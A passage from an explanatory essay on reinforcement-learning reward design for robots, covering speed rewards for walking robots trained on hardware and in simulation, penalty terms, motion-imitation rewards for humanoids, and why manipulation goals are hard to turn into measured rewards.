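and any speed between v* and 2v* earned the full reward of 1. There was also a small penalty for turning. Suppose the target is 0.5 m/s and the estimator always shows 70% of the true speed. A robot walking at 0.4 m/s should earn 0.9 but earns 0.78, while one standing still earns 0.5 either way. Faster walking still earns more, so the learner improves in the right direction. It will overshoot a little, because the estimate reaches 0.5 m/s only when the robot is really moving at 0.71 m/s. An error that shrinks every speed by the same proportion is much less harmful than slipping, which favours some gaits over others.

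The A1 learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, each of which took about 20 minutes in total and used about 17 minutes of data. It also learned on a memory-foam mattress, a thick layer of bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. A second policy, trained beforehand, got it back on its feet after falls. When someone picked the robot up to turn it round, the program detected the missing foot contacts and set the reward to 0, because the robot might otherwise have earned reward for being carried.

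In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave the same type of robot a longer task, which began with the robot on its back. Their reward had five terms in a fixed order: one for being upright, three for holding the hips, shoulders and knees in a standing pose, and one for forward velocity. Each term counted only after the robot had largely satisfied the earlier ones, so the robot got no reward for velocity until it was standing. The robot learned a model of its own movements and practised both in that model and on the floor. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. A standard algorithm with the same reward learned only to roll over.

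Bohlinger and colleagues cut the movement time further, to eight minutes, with a more efficient algorithm and a velocity estimate that combined data from the IMU and the legs. Their 12-kg robot reached 0.85 m/s in an office and fell 15 times during training. But they describe the velocity estimate as a constant limit on learning, and it caused more trouble when they trained the robot to walk in any direction. In simulation, they had helped one version of the policy by starting with easy directions and adding harder ones once the robot reached 95% of the target speed. On the real robot, the estimate was too noisy to show when it had reached that speed. Without the gradual increase in difficulty, that version learned only to stand. A second version, which adjusted a ready-made stepping rhythm, reached 0.25 m/s forwards and 0.15 m/s sideways.

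A heavier robot makes falls more dangerous. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) trained a 60-kg four-legged robot from scratch within an hour without a fall. A tracking camera on the robot measured its forward speed. Their program reduced the weight of the speed reward as the body's tilt approached a set limit, so the robot gained nothing by going faster when it was close to tipping over. The policy also began with a built-in stepping rhythm and moved only eight joints, which made the task easier.

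| Study | Robot | Source of the speed signal | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohl and Stone, 2004 | Three Aibos | Time between landmarks | About 3 hours | 0.29 m/s |
| Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018 | Minitaur | Motion capture | About 2 hours | 0.32 m/s |
| Hafner and colleagues, 2020 | Four-legged Daisy | Lowest foot and IMU | About 2 hours | 0.3 m/s |
| Smith and colleagues, 2022 | Unitree A1 | Legs and IMU, Kalman filter | 20 minutes | Walked on five surfaces |
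| Bohlinger and colleagues, 2025 | HoneyBadger | Legs and IMU, Kalman filter | 25 minutes (8 of movement) | 0.85 m/s |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025 | Unitree B1 | On-board tracking camera | Under 1 hour | No falls in training |

Between 2018 and 2025, training times fell from hours to minutes, even though several later teams replaced motion capture with less accurate on-board estimates. The robots and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but better sensors can't explain the improvement. Smith and colleagues credit careful implementation and algorithms that learn more from each step. For four-legged robots on ordinary ground, a rough estimate of forward velocity has been good enough to use as a reward.

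### Humanoids

Learning to walk directly on hardware is harder for a humanoid. *Robot Trains Robot* treats simulation as an effective way to teach humanoids to walk. It reserves training from scratch on the robot for swinging while hanging from cables, which is difficult to simulate. The reward for swinging is the strength of the rhythmic pull that a force sensor measures.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, have proposed a walking reward for humanoids that needs only the IMU. The program turns the commanded speed into a target acceleration, and the robot earns reward for matching it:

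r = ā(2ḡ − ā)/α²,

where ā is the measured acceleration, ḡ the target (both smoothed over about a quarter of a second, because every stride speeds the body up and slows it down) and α the maximum acceleration allowed. A robot that stands still has ā = 0 and earns nothing, and the reward is highest when ā equals ḡ.

But at a steady walking speed, the acceleration is zero, so this term can't distinguish walking from standing. Bohlinger and Peters therefore add a second term for holding the commanded speed. The program estimates that speed by adding up acceleration, which brings back the drift. Over one of their 12-second attempts, a constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² would produce a speed error of 0.24 m/s, about half the commanded speed of 0.5 m/s. So far they have tested the method only in simulation, where the IMU has no errors, and they expect errors to build up in the second term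 on a real robot.

In those simulations, two humanoid models learned to walk from about 13 minutes of experience, but each fell about 440 times, or roughly once every two seconds. Almost all of the falls happened before the models could walk. On hardware, even with a perfect speed sensor, someone or something would have to stand the robot up after each fall, and each fall would wear the machine down.

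## Training legged robots in simulation, where the reward need not be measured

The hundreds of falls in Bohlinger and Peters' humanoid tests were not a problem, because a simulator can instantly put a fallen robot back on its feet. The simulator also stores the exact speed of the robot's body, so nobody has to estimate it from accelerometers and slipping feet. Most of the best walking robots were trained in simulation. Their rewards include many terms besides forward speed, because the simulator provides every physical quantity without any measurement, and designers can reward or penalise many of them at once.

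### The terms of a walking reward

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, to cross rough ground and climb stairs. The reward at each time step was a weighted sum of nine terms, where φ stands for the tracking formula explained below:

| Term | What the simulator computes | Weight |
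|---|---|---|
| Speed | φ(commanded minus actual horizontal velocity) | 1 |
| Turning | φ(commanded minus actual turning rate) | 0.5 |
| Bouncing | −(vertical velocity)² | 4 |
| Rocking | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint velocities)² | 0.001 |
| Torque | −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 |
| Smoothness | −(rate of change of the joint targets)² | 0.25 |
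| Collisions | −(number of knocks to knees, shanks or toes) | 0.001 |
| Long steps | Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s | 2 |

The weights look very unequal because the quantities have different units. If each of the robot's 12 joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800, and the penalty is 4,800 × 0.00002 = 0.096, about a tenth of the speed term's maximum. At 40 newton-metres per joint, the penalty is 0.38.

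The speed term has the form

r = exp(−(v_cmd − v)²/s),

where v_cmd is the commanded velocity, v the actual velocity, and s sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Rudin and colleagues used s = 0.25. With a command of 1.0 m/s, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s scores exp(−0.25/0.25) = 0.37, and one moving at 0.9 m/s scores exp(−0.01/0.25) = 0.96. A robot that stands still scores 0.02. Going too fast lowers the score just as much as going too slowly (1.5 m/s also earns 0.37), so the robot learns to obey a joystick instead of running as fast as it can.

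Far from the target, the reward curve is almost flat. With a command of 5 m/s, standing still and walking at 1 m/s both score almost zero, so the learner gets almost no indication that walking is better. In a talk on putting learned controllers onto real robots, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin describes how a project with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, avoided this problem. The project began training with commands of up to 1 m/s and raised them as the robot improved, until it ran at over 5 m/s, compared with 1.25 m/s for the factory controller.

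None of the nine terms directly rewards posture or lifting the feet to a given height, but many later reward functions include such terms. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses five rewards and nine penalties for a four-legged robot, including a penalty for tilting the body and a reward for raising each foot to about 8 cm. It also penalises any foot that moves while touching the ground. The designer can get the exact amount of slip from the simulator and subtract it from the reward.

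### What goes wrong without the penalties

Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, retrained a simulated ANYmal robot for an 18-metre obstacle course, removing a different reward term each time. With the full reward, the robot could be expected to complete at least 87% of its attempts. Without the smoothness penalty, which discourages abrupt changes between consecutive actions, it completed 0.2%. Without the torque penalty it completed 1.2%, and its squared torques roughly doubled. Completion fell to 45% without the collision penalty and to 66% without a reward for trotting. Removing a penalty for changes in torque made no measurable difference, probably because its weight was a million times smaller than that of the smoothness penalty. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues compared the policies after a quarter of the full training time, so some might have recovered with more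 training.

Other terms have narrower effects. In *PGTT* (2025), removing a reward for moving each foot in time with a set stepping rhythm lowered the success rate on stairs from 83.4% to 75.5%, but the robot still followed its speed commands about as well. Some terms mainly affect how the gait looks. Before Rudin and colleagues tuned the weights on these terms, the simulated robots often dragged a leg or held their bodies oddly high or low.

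A few penalties protect the hardware or guard against faults in the simulator. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises dragging the feet, which would wear them out, and sudden jumps in the force on a foot, which would jolt the motors. It also penalises the absolute value of mechanical work, calculated as torque times joint velocity. This product is negative when an outside force drives a joint backwards, so without the absolute value, the penalty would become a reward whenever the simulated ground pushed the leg in an unrealistic way.

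The *Acrobotics* robot ran on average 41% faster than commanded, probably because its reward for heading towards the next goal was at its maximum for any speed above the commanded one. The exact speed was available in the simulator, so the fault was in the reward rule itself, as in the boat race.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, found that low penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural movement, while high ones led the robot to stand still. The tracking formula helps explain why high penalties have this effect. Suppose the command is 1.0 m/s and the robot's first clumsy steps move it at 0.3 m/s, which scores 0.14. If its jerky movements incur 0.2 in penalties, the total is −0.06, which is worse than the 0.02 for standing still.

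Their solution was to start with weak penalties and strengthen them during training. They multiplied every penalty by a factor k, which began at 0.3 and changed after each round of learning according to

k_new = k^0.997.

After 500 rounds the penalties have about 76% of their full weight, and after 1,000 rounds about 94%. In the example above, multiplying the penalties by 0.3 reduces them to 0.06, so the clumsy steps now score 0.08, which is better than standing still. The robot first learns to walk and then learns to walk efficiently.

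Falls need separate treatment because they usually end the attempt. Morgenstein warns that if the total reward is negative, the robot will learn to end the attempt early by falling. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 at each time step, with 50 time steps a second. It loses 100 if it stays upright for 20 seconds, but only 2.5 if it falls after half a second. Hwangbo and colleagues gave a fixed penalty for a fall. Morgenstein prefers a small bonus for every time step the robot stays up, which keeps the total positive. A large penalty for falling can also spoil the gait. He describes humanoids that take many small, stuttering steps to stay upright, a fault he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome".

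### From the simulator to the robot

Hwangbo and colleagues' 2019 work on ANYmal established much of the method that later teams followed. The team first built a model of the robot. The rigid parts were fairly easy to model, since design drawings gave their shapes and approximate masses. The joints were much harder, because each contains a motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software with their own delays. The team therefore moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes, recorded more than a million measurements, and used them to train a small neural network to predict the torque a joint would actually produce. Its average error on new data of the same kind was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed perfect motors.

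A simulator can also run many copies of the robot at once. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 ANYmals on a single graphics processor. Each copy took 24 time steps, the algorithm updated the shared policy, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times. This took less than 20 minutes and produced about 147 million time steps, equivalent to 34 days of walking for a single robot.

At every step, the program reads the true state of each copy and computes the reward from it. Many teams also give the true state to the critic, the network that learns the value function. Morgenstein notes that exact knowledge of ground friction or foot height helps the critic judge the policy's actions. The robot does not need the critic after training, so the critic's inputs need not be available on the real robot.

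The program also varies the physics so that the policy cannot depend on one version of the simulated world. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal whose parts differed in mass by up to 15%. Rudin and colleagues gave each copy a different ground friction and pushed it every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s. They also arranged the terrain in levels of difficulty, with steps rising from 5 cm to 20 cm and slopes steepening to 25 degrees. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of ground moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down.

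The policy receives only information that the real robot can supply. Rudin and colleagues gave it the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and speeds, the previous action, and 108 heights of the surrounding ground. During training they added noise to most of these inputs, basing the noise partly on measurements from the real sensors. Some teams first train a "teacher" policy on perfect information and then train a "student" to copy it using only sensor data.

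Finally, engineers copy the policy onto the robot unchanged. It turns sensor readings into joint targets, and no program on the robot computes a reward. Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal reached 1.5 m/s, beating its previous record of 1.2 m/s, and a second policy got it up from all nine fallen positions tested. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the team replaced a joint drive with one whose spring was three times stiffer. Rudin and colleagues' robot climbed real stairs, but errors in its laser-scanned map of the ground made it less reliable than in simulation, so they limited its speed to 0.6 m/s.

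These robots still needed an estimate of their speed, because velocity was one of the policy's inputs. When Gagné-Labelle and colleagues withheld it in simulation, completion of the obstacle course fell to about 10%. Morgenstein recommends building a good velocity estimator before trying anything more elaborate. If the estimate is too high, the robot may slow down or stumble, but unlike an error in the reward, this does not change what counts as good walking. Training can also prepare the policy for such errors, as Hwangbo and colleagues did by adding up to 0.08 m/s of noise to its velocity input.

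### Fewer terms for humanoids

Rudin and colleagues tried their reward on other simulated robots. The smaller Unitree A1 needed lighter torque penalties, and the two-legged Cassie learned to walk only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. Rewards for humanoids have often had more terms than those for four-legged robots. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) used 14 terms for a four-legged ANYmal and 16 for a humanoid, one of which kept its arms from straying.

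Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, report that many such rewards have more than 20 terms, which makes them hard to tune. They reduced theirs to a short list:

- following the commanded speed and turning rate;
- lifting the feet to a suitable height;
- staying near a default pose;
- keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed;
- staying upright, with a bonus for every step without a fall;
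- changing actions smoothly.

The penalties grew stronger as the simulated robots stayed upright for longer. Training took 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card and included uneven ground, delayed actions and repeated pushes. The policies then ran on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

The list has no torque penalty, although removing that term had ruined the *Acrobotics* policy. The robots, tasks and learning algorithms differ, and the default-pose and smoothness terms may have some of the same effect. How useful a penalty is evidently depends on the rest of the reward, so there is no standard set that every walking robot needs.

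### Rewards for copying recorded motion

None of these terms describes a natural human walk, so a humanoid can follow its speed command while holding its arms stiffly and landing on flat feet. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines terms for speed, power use and robustness with one for matching recorded human walking, including heel strikes and swinging arms. Figure trained the policy entirely in simulation and ran it on ten real robots without adjusting it for any of them.

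Other teams replaced the velocity reward with a reward for imitating recordings of human movement. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *SONIC* that a reward for walking forward provides little guidance for dancing or getting up from the floor, so a designer has to write a new reward for each skill. A recording supplies a target pose for every instant, and one formula can serve for all recordings. The approach came from computer animation, where the 2018 system DeepMimic used it for simulated characters. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a general shift in humanoid control from task-specific rewards to this kind of imitation.

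This differs from the usual kind of imitation learning because the recording shows poses but not the motor commands that would produce them. A person's limbs also differ from the robot's in length and weight, so software first fits the recorded poses to the robot's body. Reinforcement learning then has to find actions that reproduce those poses without the robot falling.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, compare selected parts of the robot's body with the recording in four ways: position (p), orientation (R), velocity (v) and rate of rotation (w). The reward is

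r = exp(−e_p/σ_p²) + exp(−e_R/σ_R²) + exp(−e_v/σ_v²) + exp(−e_w/σ_w²),

where each e is the squared error averaged over the body parts and each σ sets the tolerance. This is the velocity-tracking formula applied to the whole body. *PHUMA* (2025) lists a position tolerance of 0.3 m for this reward. If every body part is 10 cm out of place, the position term is exp(−0.01/0.09) = 0.89, and if every part is 30 cm out, it is 0.37. Liao and colleagues subtract only three penalties: for approaching the limits of the joints, for jerky actions and for collisions between parts of the robot.

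After a push, a robot may be dancing correctly but half a metre from where the recording places it. A reward based on absolute positions would penalise every limb for that displacement. Liao and colleagues therefore shift the recording horizontally and turn it to match the robot's current location and heading before comparing the limbs. An attempt ends early if the robot tips too far or if a hand or foot is too high or too low compared with the recording. New attempts start more often in the parts of the recording where the robot has failed most. With these rules, a real humanoid learned to sprint, turn cartwheels and spin in mid-air.

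The recording is now part of the reward rule, so faults in it become faults in the reward. If software fits a pose badly and puts a foot below the floor, the robot earns reward for trying to push its own foot through the floor. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore discarded every clip in which the fitted robot passed through the floor, collided with itself or appeared to float. They kept 30,652 of the 35,252 clips in one collection.

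### How good the motion trackers are

Luo and colleagues trained a policy on 700 hours of human movement, using 128 graphics processors for a week. On a real Unitree G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 test motions, compared with all 124 in simulation. Its average position error rose only from 22 mm to 26 mm, but the error at the feet rose from 29 mm to 54 mm because real contact differs most from simulated contact there. In simulation, with velocity commands of up to 5 m/s, the policy stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 for a controller built specifically for velocity tracking, which failed mostly at higher speeds.

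By late 2026, such trackers had become common tools. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) reports a tracker that handles uneven terrain, contact with objects and recovery from falls. A second type of humanoid could use it after some further training. *MimicAll* (2026) applies one tracking reward to several humanoids. Trackers also serve as a starting point for other skills. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), the company Skild AI taught its robots football with drills based on human motion and then with simulated matches in which they pursued goals.

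In November 2026, Cao and colleagues released a tracker and compared it with nine others. Its reward covers 14 parts of the body, and its main version was trained on 850 hours of public recordings, which took about 6,000 GPU-hours. An experimental training method achieved similar accuracy on ordinary movements with less than 1% of that computing time, but it completed fewer clips in a broader test. Performance on floor movements is still uneven. In one simulated benchmark, none of the trackers completed more than a third of them, though several completed over 80% in another.

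Cao and colleagues also measured the controllers on a real G1 with motion capture. The main version kept its body parts within about 3 cm of the recording on average, measured relative to the pelvis. But after clips lasting 13.5 to 32 seconds, it had drifted 1.15 m from its intended position, because it receives no information about where it is in the room. It had drifted much less on the same clips in simulation. A second version ended 6 cm away when it received its position from the motion-capture cameras, and 12 cm away when it used a laser scanner on the robot. A metre of drift may not matter in a dance, but it does matter when placing a bottle on a table, unless a person steers the robot and corrects the error.

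### Success without a measured reward

These tests used motion-capture cameras to evaluate finished controllers and, for the second version, to provide an input, but never to provide a reward. ANYmal on the stairs and Figure's ten robots also ran without a measured reward. Legged robots can learn to walk on hardware, as Haarnoja and colleagues showed with motion capture and later teams showed with on-board speed estimates. But the most capable walking robots learned in simulation, so their developers did not have to solve the problem of measuring a reward in the physical world.

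Even with an exactly computed reward, Hwangbo and colleagues also needed an accurate simulation of the joints. They trained two further policies with the same procedure and reward as their record-speed policy, but replaced the learned model of the joints. One used perfect motors and the other used equations that the team had spent more than a week tuning. On the real ANYmal, both policies shook the legs violently and could not take a single step without falling.

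Someone also still had to write the reward. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that designing and tuning it for walking took about two days for a person who understood the task and the method. The reward for getting up after a fall took about a week, partly because the person designing it was new to real robots. Standing up was no harder to specify than walking, but the team had to revise the reward several times to rule out hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and blows to fragile parts.

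## Why manipulation goals are hard to turn into a measured reward

The rewards for walking and for getting up after a fall mainly describe the robot's own body. A reward for manipulation has to describe other objects and how they relate to each other, such as a cup on a shelf or a lid on a jar, and proprioception provides little information about those objects.

Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, split the state into parts:

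S = S_r × S_w × Ω₁ × … × Ω_k,

where S_r describes the robot, S_w the general surroundings, and each Ω one of the k objects that matter for the task. A walking reward depends mainly on S_r, along with the contact between feet and ground. A manipulation reward depends mainly on the Ωs. The robot's motors directly change only S_r, so the robot has to reach a position from which it can push or grip an object before it can move it. Until then, the objects stay as they are whatever the robot does, and a reward based on the goal alone gives the learner nothing to compare. A walking robot avoids this problem because its feet are already on the ground.

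### Writing the rule and measuring the result

A manipulation reward can be difficult in two independent ways. The designer may struggle to state what counts as success, or the robot may have no reliable way to detect it. Everyday tasks combine these difficulties differently:

| Task | Can a designer write the rule? | Can a robot measure the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole | Yes: the peg is 20 mm deep | Partly: the hand and the hole hide the tip, but the gripper's height gives the depth if the peg has not slipped |
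| Closed drawer | Yes: the gap is under 2 mm | Usually: the front of the drawer is in plain view |
| Tightened screw | Yes: the screw resists a set torque | Not with a camera alone |
| Folded shirt | With difficulty: many shapes count as folded | With difficulty: the layers hide each other |
| Tidy table | Only for one person's idea of tidy | Mostly: a camera overhead can locate most objects |
| Egg moved unbroken | Yes: the egg is in the new place, without a crack | Partly: its position is easy to check, a hairline crack underneath is not |

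Some manipulation goals are hard to define, and others are hard to measure. A better camera would not settle what counts as a tidy table, while checking that a screw is tight requires knowing its torque, however precisely "tight" is defined. The drawer task is fairly easy to define and measure, so using an arm does not in itself make a reward difficult. Engineers can add sensors for many of these tasks, but usually for only one task at a time.

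### What a camera misses

A hand tends to cover the object it is handling. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) trained a robot hand to turn objects to a requested orientation using a single depth camera, but its fingers kept blocking the camera's view. The robot could infer contact only from these partly blocked images. Chen and colleagues suspect that it dropped objects partly because it lacked information about contact, slipping and force. In tests without a table underneath, it dropped a duck-shaped object in 56% of trials.

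Putting a plug into a socket raises the same problem as inserting the peg. In *Contact SLAM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call work with a blocked view "blind manipulation". Their robot assembles a socket using touch and prior knowledge of the scene.

Force is hard to judge even with a clear view. A loosely driven screw can look the same as a tight one, and an egg in a safe grip looks much like one about to crack. The visual clue would be a slight deformation where the finger presses, but cameras often miss it, according to *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025).

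*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared policies that used touch sensors with policies that used a wrist camera. Both also used other cameras. On all three contact-rich tasks, the policies with touch succeeded more often, and the difference was statistically significant on two. Touch helped less when the robot only had to place an object. The study used one robot and one training seed, and tested inputs to the policy rather than rewards. However, a reward that depends on contact requires the same information.

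A robot can detect some results only by acting on them. Kroemer and colleagues give the example of pulling on a door to make sure it is locked. Such a test takes time and can undo the result, since pulling on a drawer to check its latch will open the drawer if the latch has not caught.

A manipulation robot may also need to measure success after training to decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues' hand stopped when the policy's commands had become small and a neural network predicted that little rotation remained. Large errors mostly came from stopping at the wrong moment. One object that looked nearly symmetrical often ended up about 180 degrees from its target. A robot that follows a walking command doesn't need to detect when to stop, because it keeps going until the command changes.

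### What a formula leaves out

The pose of a rigid object takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so one formula can compare almost any rigid object with its target. *COWBOY* (2026), a system that trains robots to handle objects in simulation, uses five imaginary points attached to the object, one at its centre and four at a distance of 20 cm. The error is

e = (1/5) Σ |actual position of point i − target position of point i|.

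If an object has the right orientation but is 3 cm out of place, the error is 3 cm. If it is in the right place but turned by 10 degrees in the plane of the points, the error is 2.8 cm.

Cloth has no such short description. If a program represents a shirt as a grid of 50 by 50 points, its shape takes 7,500 coordinates to describe. Comparing these coordinates with one target shape can score a neat fold below a crumpled one, because a neatly folded shirt that is a few centimetres narrower than the target has an error at most of its points, whereas a shirt with a single crumpled corner has an error at only a few.

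The rule for what counts as a tidy table depends partly on taste. A pile of papers may be clutter to one person and work in progress to another. Kroemer and colleagues note that people can convey such preferences by demonstrating a task instead of writing them down.

Goals also come with conditions that people rarely state. A robot fetching a mug should not collide with anything on the way, and one carrying an open can of soda should keep it upright. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, Elle Miller (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to find and lift an object inside a box but learned to knock the box over. A designer can add a penalty for this only after thinking of it, and the penalty must not be so large that the robot avoids reaching into the box.

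Much of this work starts again with each new task. Kroemer and colleagues write the reward for task i as

R_i = G_i − C,

where C is a background cost shared by related tasks and G_i describes the goal of one particular task. For walking, a single goal, "follow the commanded velocity", covers many speeds, directions and surfaces. Closing a drawer and folding a shirt might share a penalty for wasted energy, but they need different goal terms. Miller, a doctoral student, spent months adjusting the weights of reward terms and warns that a reward with 15 task terms probably won't carry over to another task.

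### Reach, grasp, lift and place

Most manipulation tasks have several stages, so a robot is especially unlikely to earn a sparse reward by chance. In his MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) warns that picking up and placing objects can be extremely hard to learn from sparse rewards. He suggests that locomotion may differ because dense rewards are easier to design and resets are easier to automate in simulation.

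Designers therefore often reward the stages as well. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, the reward might include:

- reach: how close the hand is to the cup;
- grasp: whether the fingers have a firm hold;
- lift: how high the cup is above the table;
- place: how close the cup is to its spot on the shelf, and whether the hand has let go.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) used a staged reward to train a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. At each of the 150 steps in an attempt, the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers at the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for a finished stack. When only a finished stack earned a reward, the arm did not learn the task. Adding the rewards for reaching and grasping taught it to grasp but not to stack. It learned to stack when the reward also rose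 smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as that brick neared the second. Rewarding only a finished stack did work when attempts began at random points along a successful run, which is easy to arrange in a simulator.

The reward values help explain why a robot can get stuck at an early stage. Ignoring the later stages, the robot earns 0.125 per step for hovering beside the brick and 0.25 per step for holding it. If a failed grasp knocks the brick out of reach, the robot earns nothing more, so trying to grasp is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. An untrained robot succeeds far less often, so it can earn more by hovering.

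The same calculation applies to a robot that is already holding the brick. If a failed attempt to stack the brick loses it, trying to stack yields more reward than holding on only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The simulated arm sometimes kept holding the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another failure, it flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. A physical robot would also have needed extra equipment to locate the bricks.

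A large enough bonus for starting the next stage can prevent hovering. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) sets the bonus for starting the grasping stage above the most the robot can earn in the approach stage. The bonus must also not repeat at every step. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, the robot receives 5 points once for inserting the new bulb. If it received them at every step while the bulb was in its socket, it could earn more by leaving the rest of the job unfinished.

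Each stage also needs a careful definition. *COWBOY* counts an object as lifted only if it is off the table, with the palm and all the fingertips within 15 cm of its centre or grasp point, so knocking the object into the air earns little reward. *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used physical robots, requires the gripper to end up at least 10 cm from the top object, so a stack that stands only because the gripper is holding it does not count.

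### When the robot has to move away from the goal

Suppose a robot is holding a jar that belongs in a closed drawer. It has to put the jar down somewhere else, open the drawer and come back for the jar. A reward for bringing the jar closer to the inside of the drawer falls as soon as the robot starts these steps, so the robot scores better by pressing the jar against the front of the drawer.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) tested distance rewards on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or pick up a box. The arm did not learn any of the three tasks with any of these rewards, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box at all. The reward that performed best was minus the squared distance from the object to its target. With distances in metres, a box 20 cm from its target scores −0.04. If an untrained arm knocks the box 10 cm in a random direction, the average score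 falls to −(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.05, so a clumsy push is worse on average than no push.

The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with a reward that only distinguished success from failure. This reward was less informative than the distance to the target, but it matched the goal. The arm learned from each failed attempt a second time, as if the target had been where the object ended up, which turned many failures into examples of success. For the pick-up task, half of the training attempts also began with the box already in the gripper.

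A distance reward can also allow for detours. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains an arm to reach around pillars. One term gives reward whenever the arm gets closer to the goal and subtracts nothing when it moves away. On its own, this term would let the arm earn reward by moving back and forth, unlike the walking reward, in which a backward step cancels a forward one. The full reward therefore adds a penalty for distance at every step and a bonus for arriving.

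Discounting creates another problem. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) considers a progress score Φ between 0 and 1, with a reward equal to the increase in Φ at each step. Over a long run, the discounted rewards add up to

J = (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀.

The robot gains by reaching a high score quickly and staying there, so it may stop just short of the goal. Suppose it has reached a score of 0.9 but is holding the object badly, and must drop back to 0.5 for 30 steps to change its grip before it can finish. With γ = 0.99, it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.5 after 30 steps, which is worth only 0.5 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.37, so it earns more by staying at 0.9.

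Potential-based shaping, a standard correction, multiplies the new score by the discount factor γ before subtracting the old one. Over a long run, staying and regripping then earn the same progress reward, so the choice between them depends on a separate reward for finishing.

The designer must still choose a sensible measure of progress. In *Fiatlux*, progress means moving the old bulb away from the socket and the new bulb towards it. Elapsed time is a poor measure because some steps are harder and slower than others. *ProgressFlip* (2026) notes that reward models that assume steady progress over time fail in long manipulation tasks.

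Moving closer can also stop being useful. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards a mobile robot for moving its base toward the place its arm has to reach, but only until the base is within a set distance. Without that limit, the robot would move its base right onto the target, where the arm could no longer reach easily.

### A running robot and a turning hand

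Younghyo Park's undated notes, *Dexterous Manipulation from Locomotion Perspective*, compare rewards for hands and legs. He uses *Visual Dexterity* as the example for hands and *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for legs, in which Margolis, Yang and colleagues trained the four-legged MIT Mini Cheetah to run at 3.9 m/s.

The running reward has 12 terms, all about the robot's own body and feet, and the main ones reward matching a commanded velocity. The reward for turning objects in the air has seven terms, five of which involve the object, and the goal is a target orientation. Park observes that a velocity goal is more short-term. The robot can match a commanded speed within a few steps, but turning an object over may take a long series of finger movements.

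He also notes that gravity presses a running robot's feet onto the ground, so contact needs no reward. Chen and colleagues had to penalise the hand for keeping its fingertips far from the object, because otherwise the fingers barely touched it during training. Their hand also faced downwards, so gravity pulled the object out of its grasp.

Two commenters on the notes, identified only as TC and PA, disagree with parts of this. They are probably Tao Chen and Pulkit Agrawal, who co-wrote both papers. PA points out that gravity also works against a legged robot that has to jump. TC replies that the effect depends on the robot's shape and the task. TC also argues that a velocity goal suits someone who wants a fast robot, while a target position suits someone who wants to send the robot somewhere. Park largely agrees and adds that gravity helps a hand hold a vegetable for peeling by keeping it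 in the palm.

These objections rule out a general law about legs and hands, which two papers from one laboratory could not have established anyway. The fingertip penalty is still good evidence that a goal for an object may need extra reward terms before learning can start. Both teams trained in simulation, so the penalty is not evidence about measurement.

### Spinning, lifting and walking gracefully

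Some tasks for hands do have a velocity-like reward. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, trained a simulated hand to spin objects with its fingertips. The main term of the reward was

r = ω · k, limited to a set range,

where ω is the object's angular velocity and k the desired axis of rotation. Like forward speed, it is available at every step and needs no end point. But Qi and colleagues found the object's angular velocity hard to measure accurately on a physical robot, so they measured its total rotation in their tests instead.

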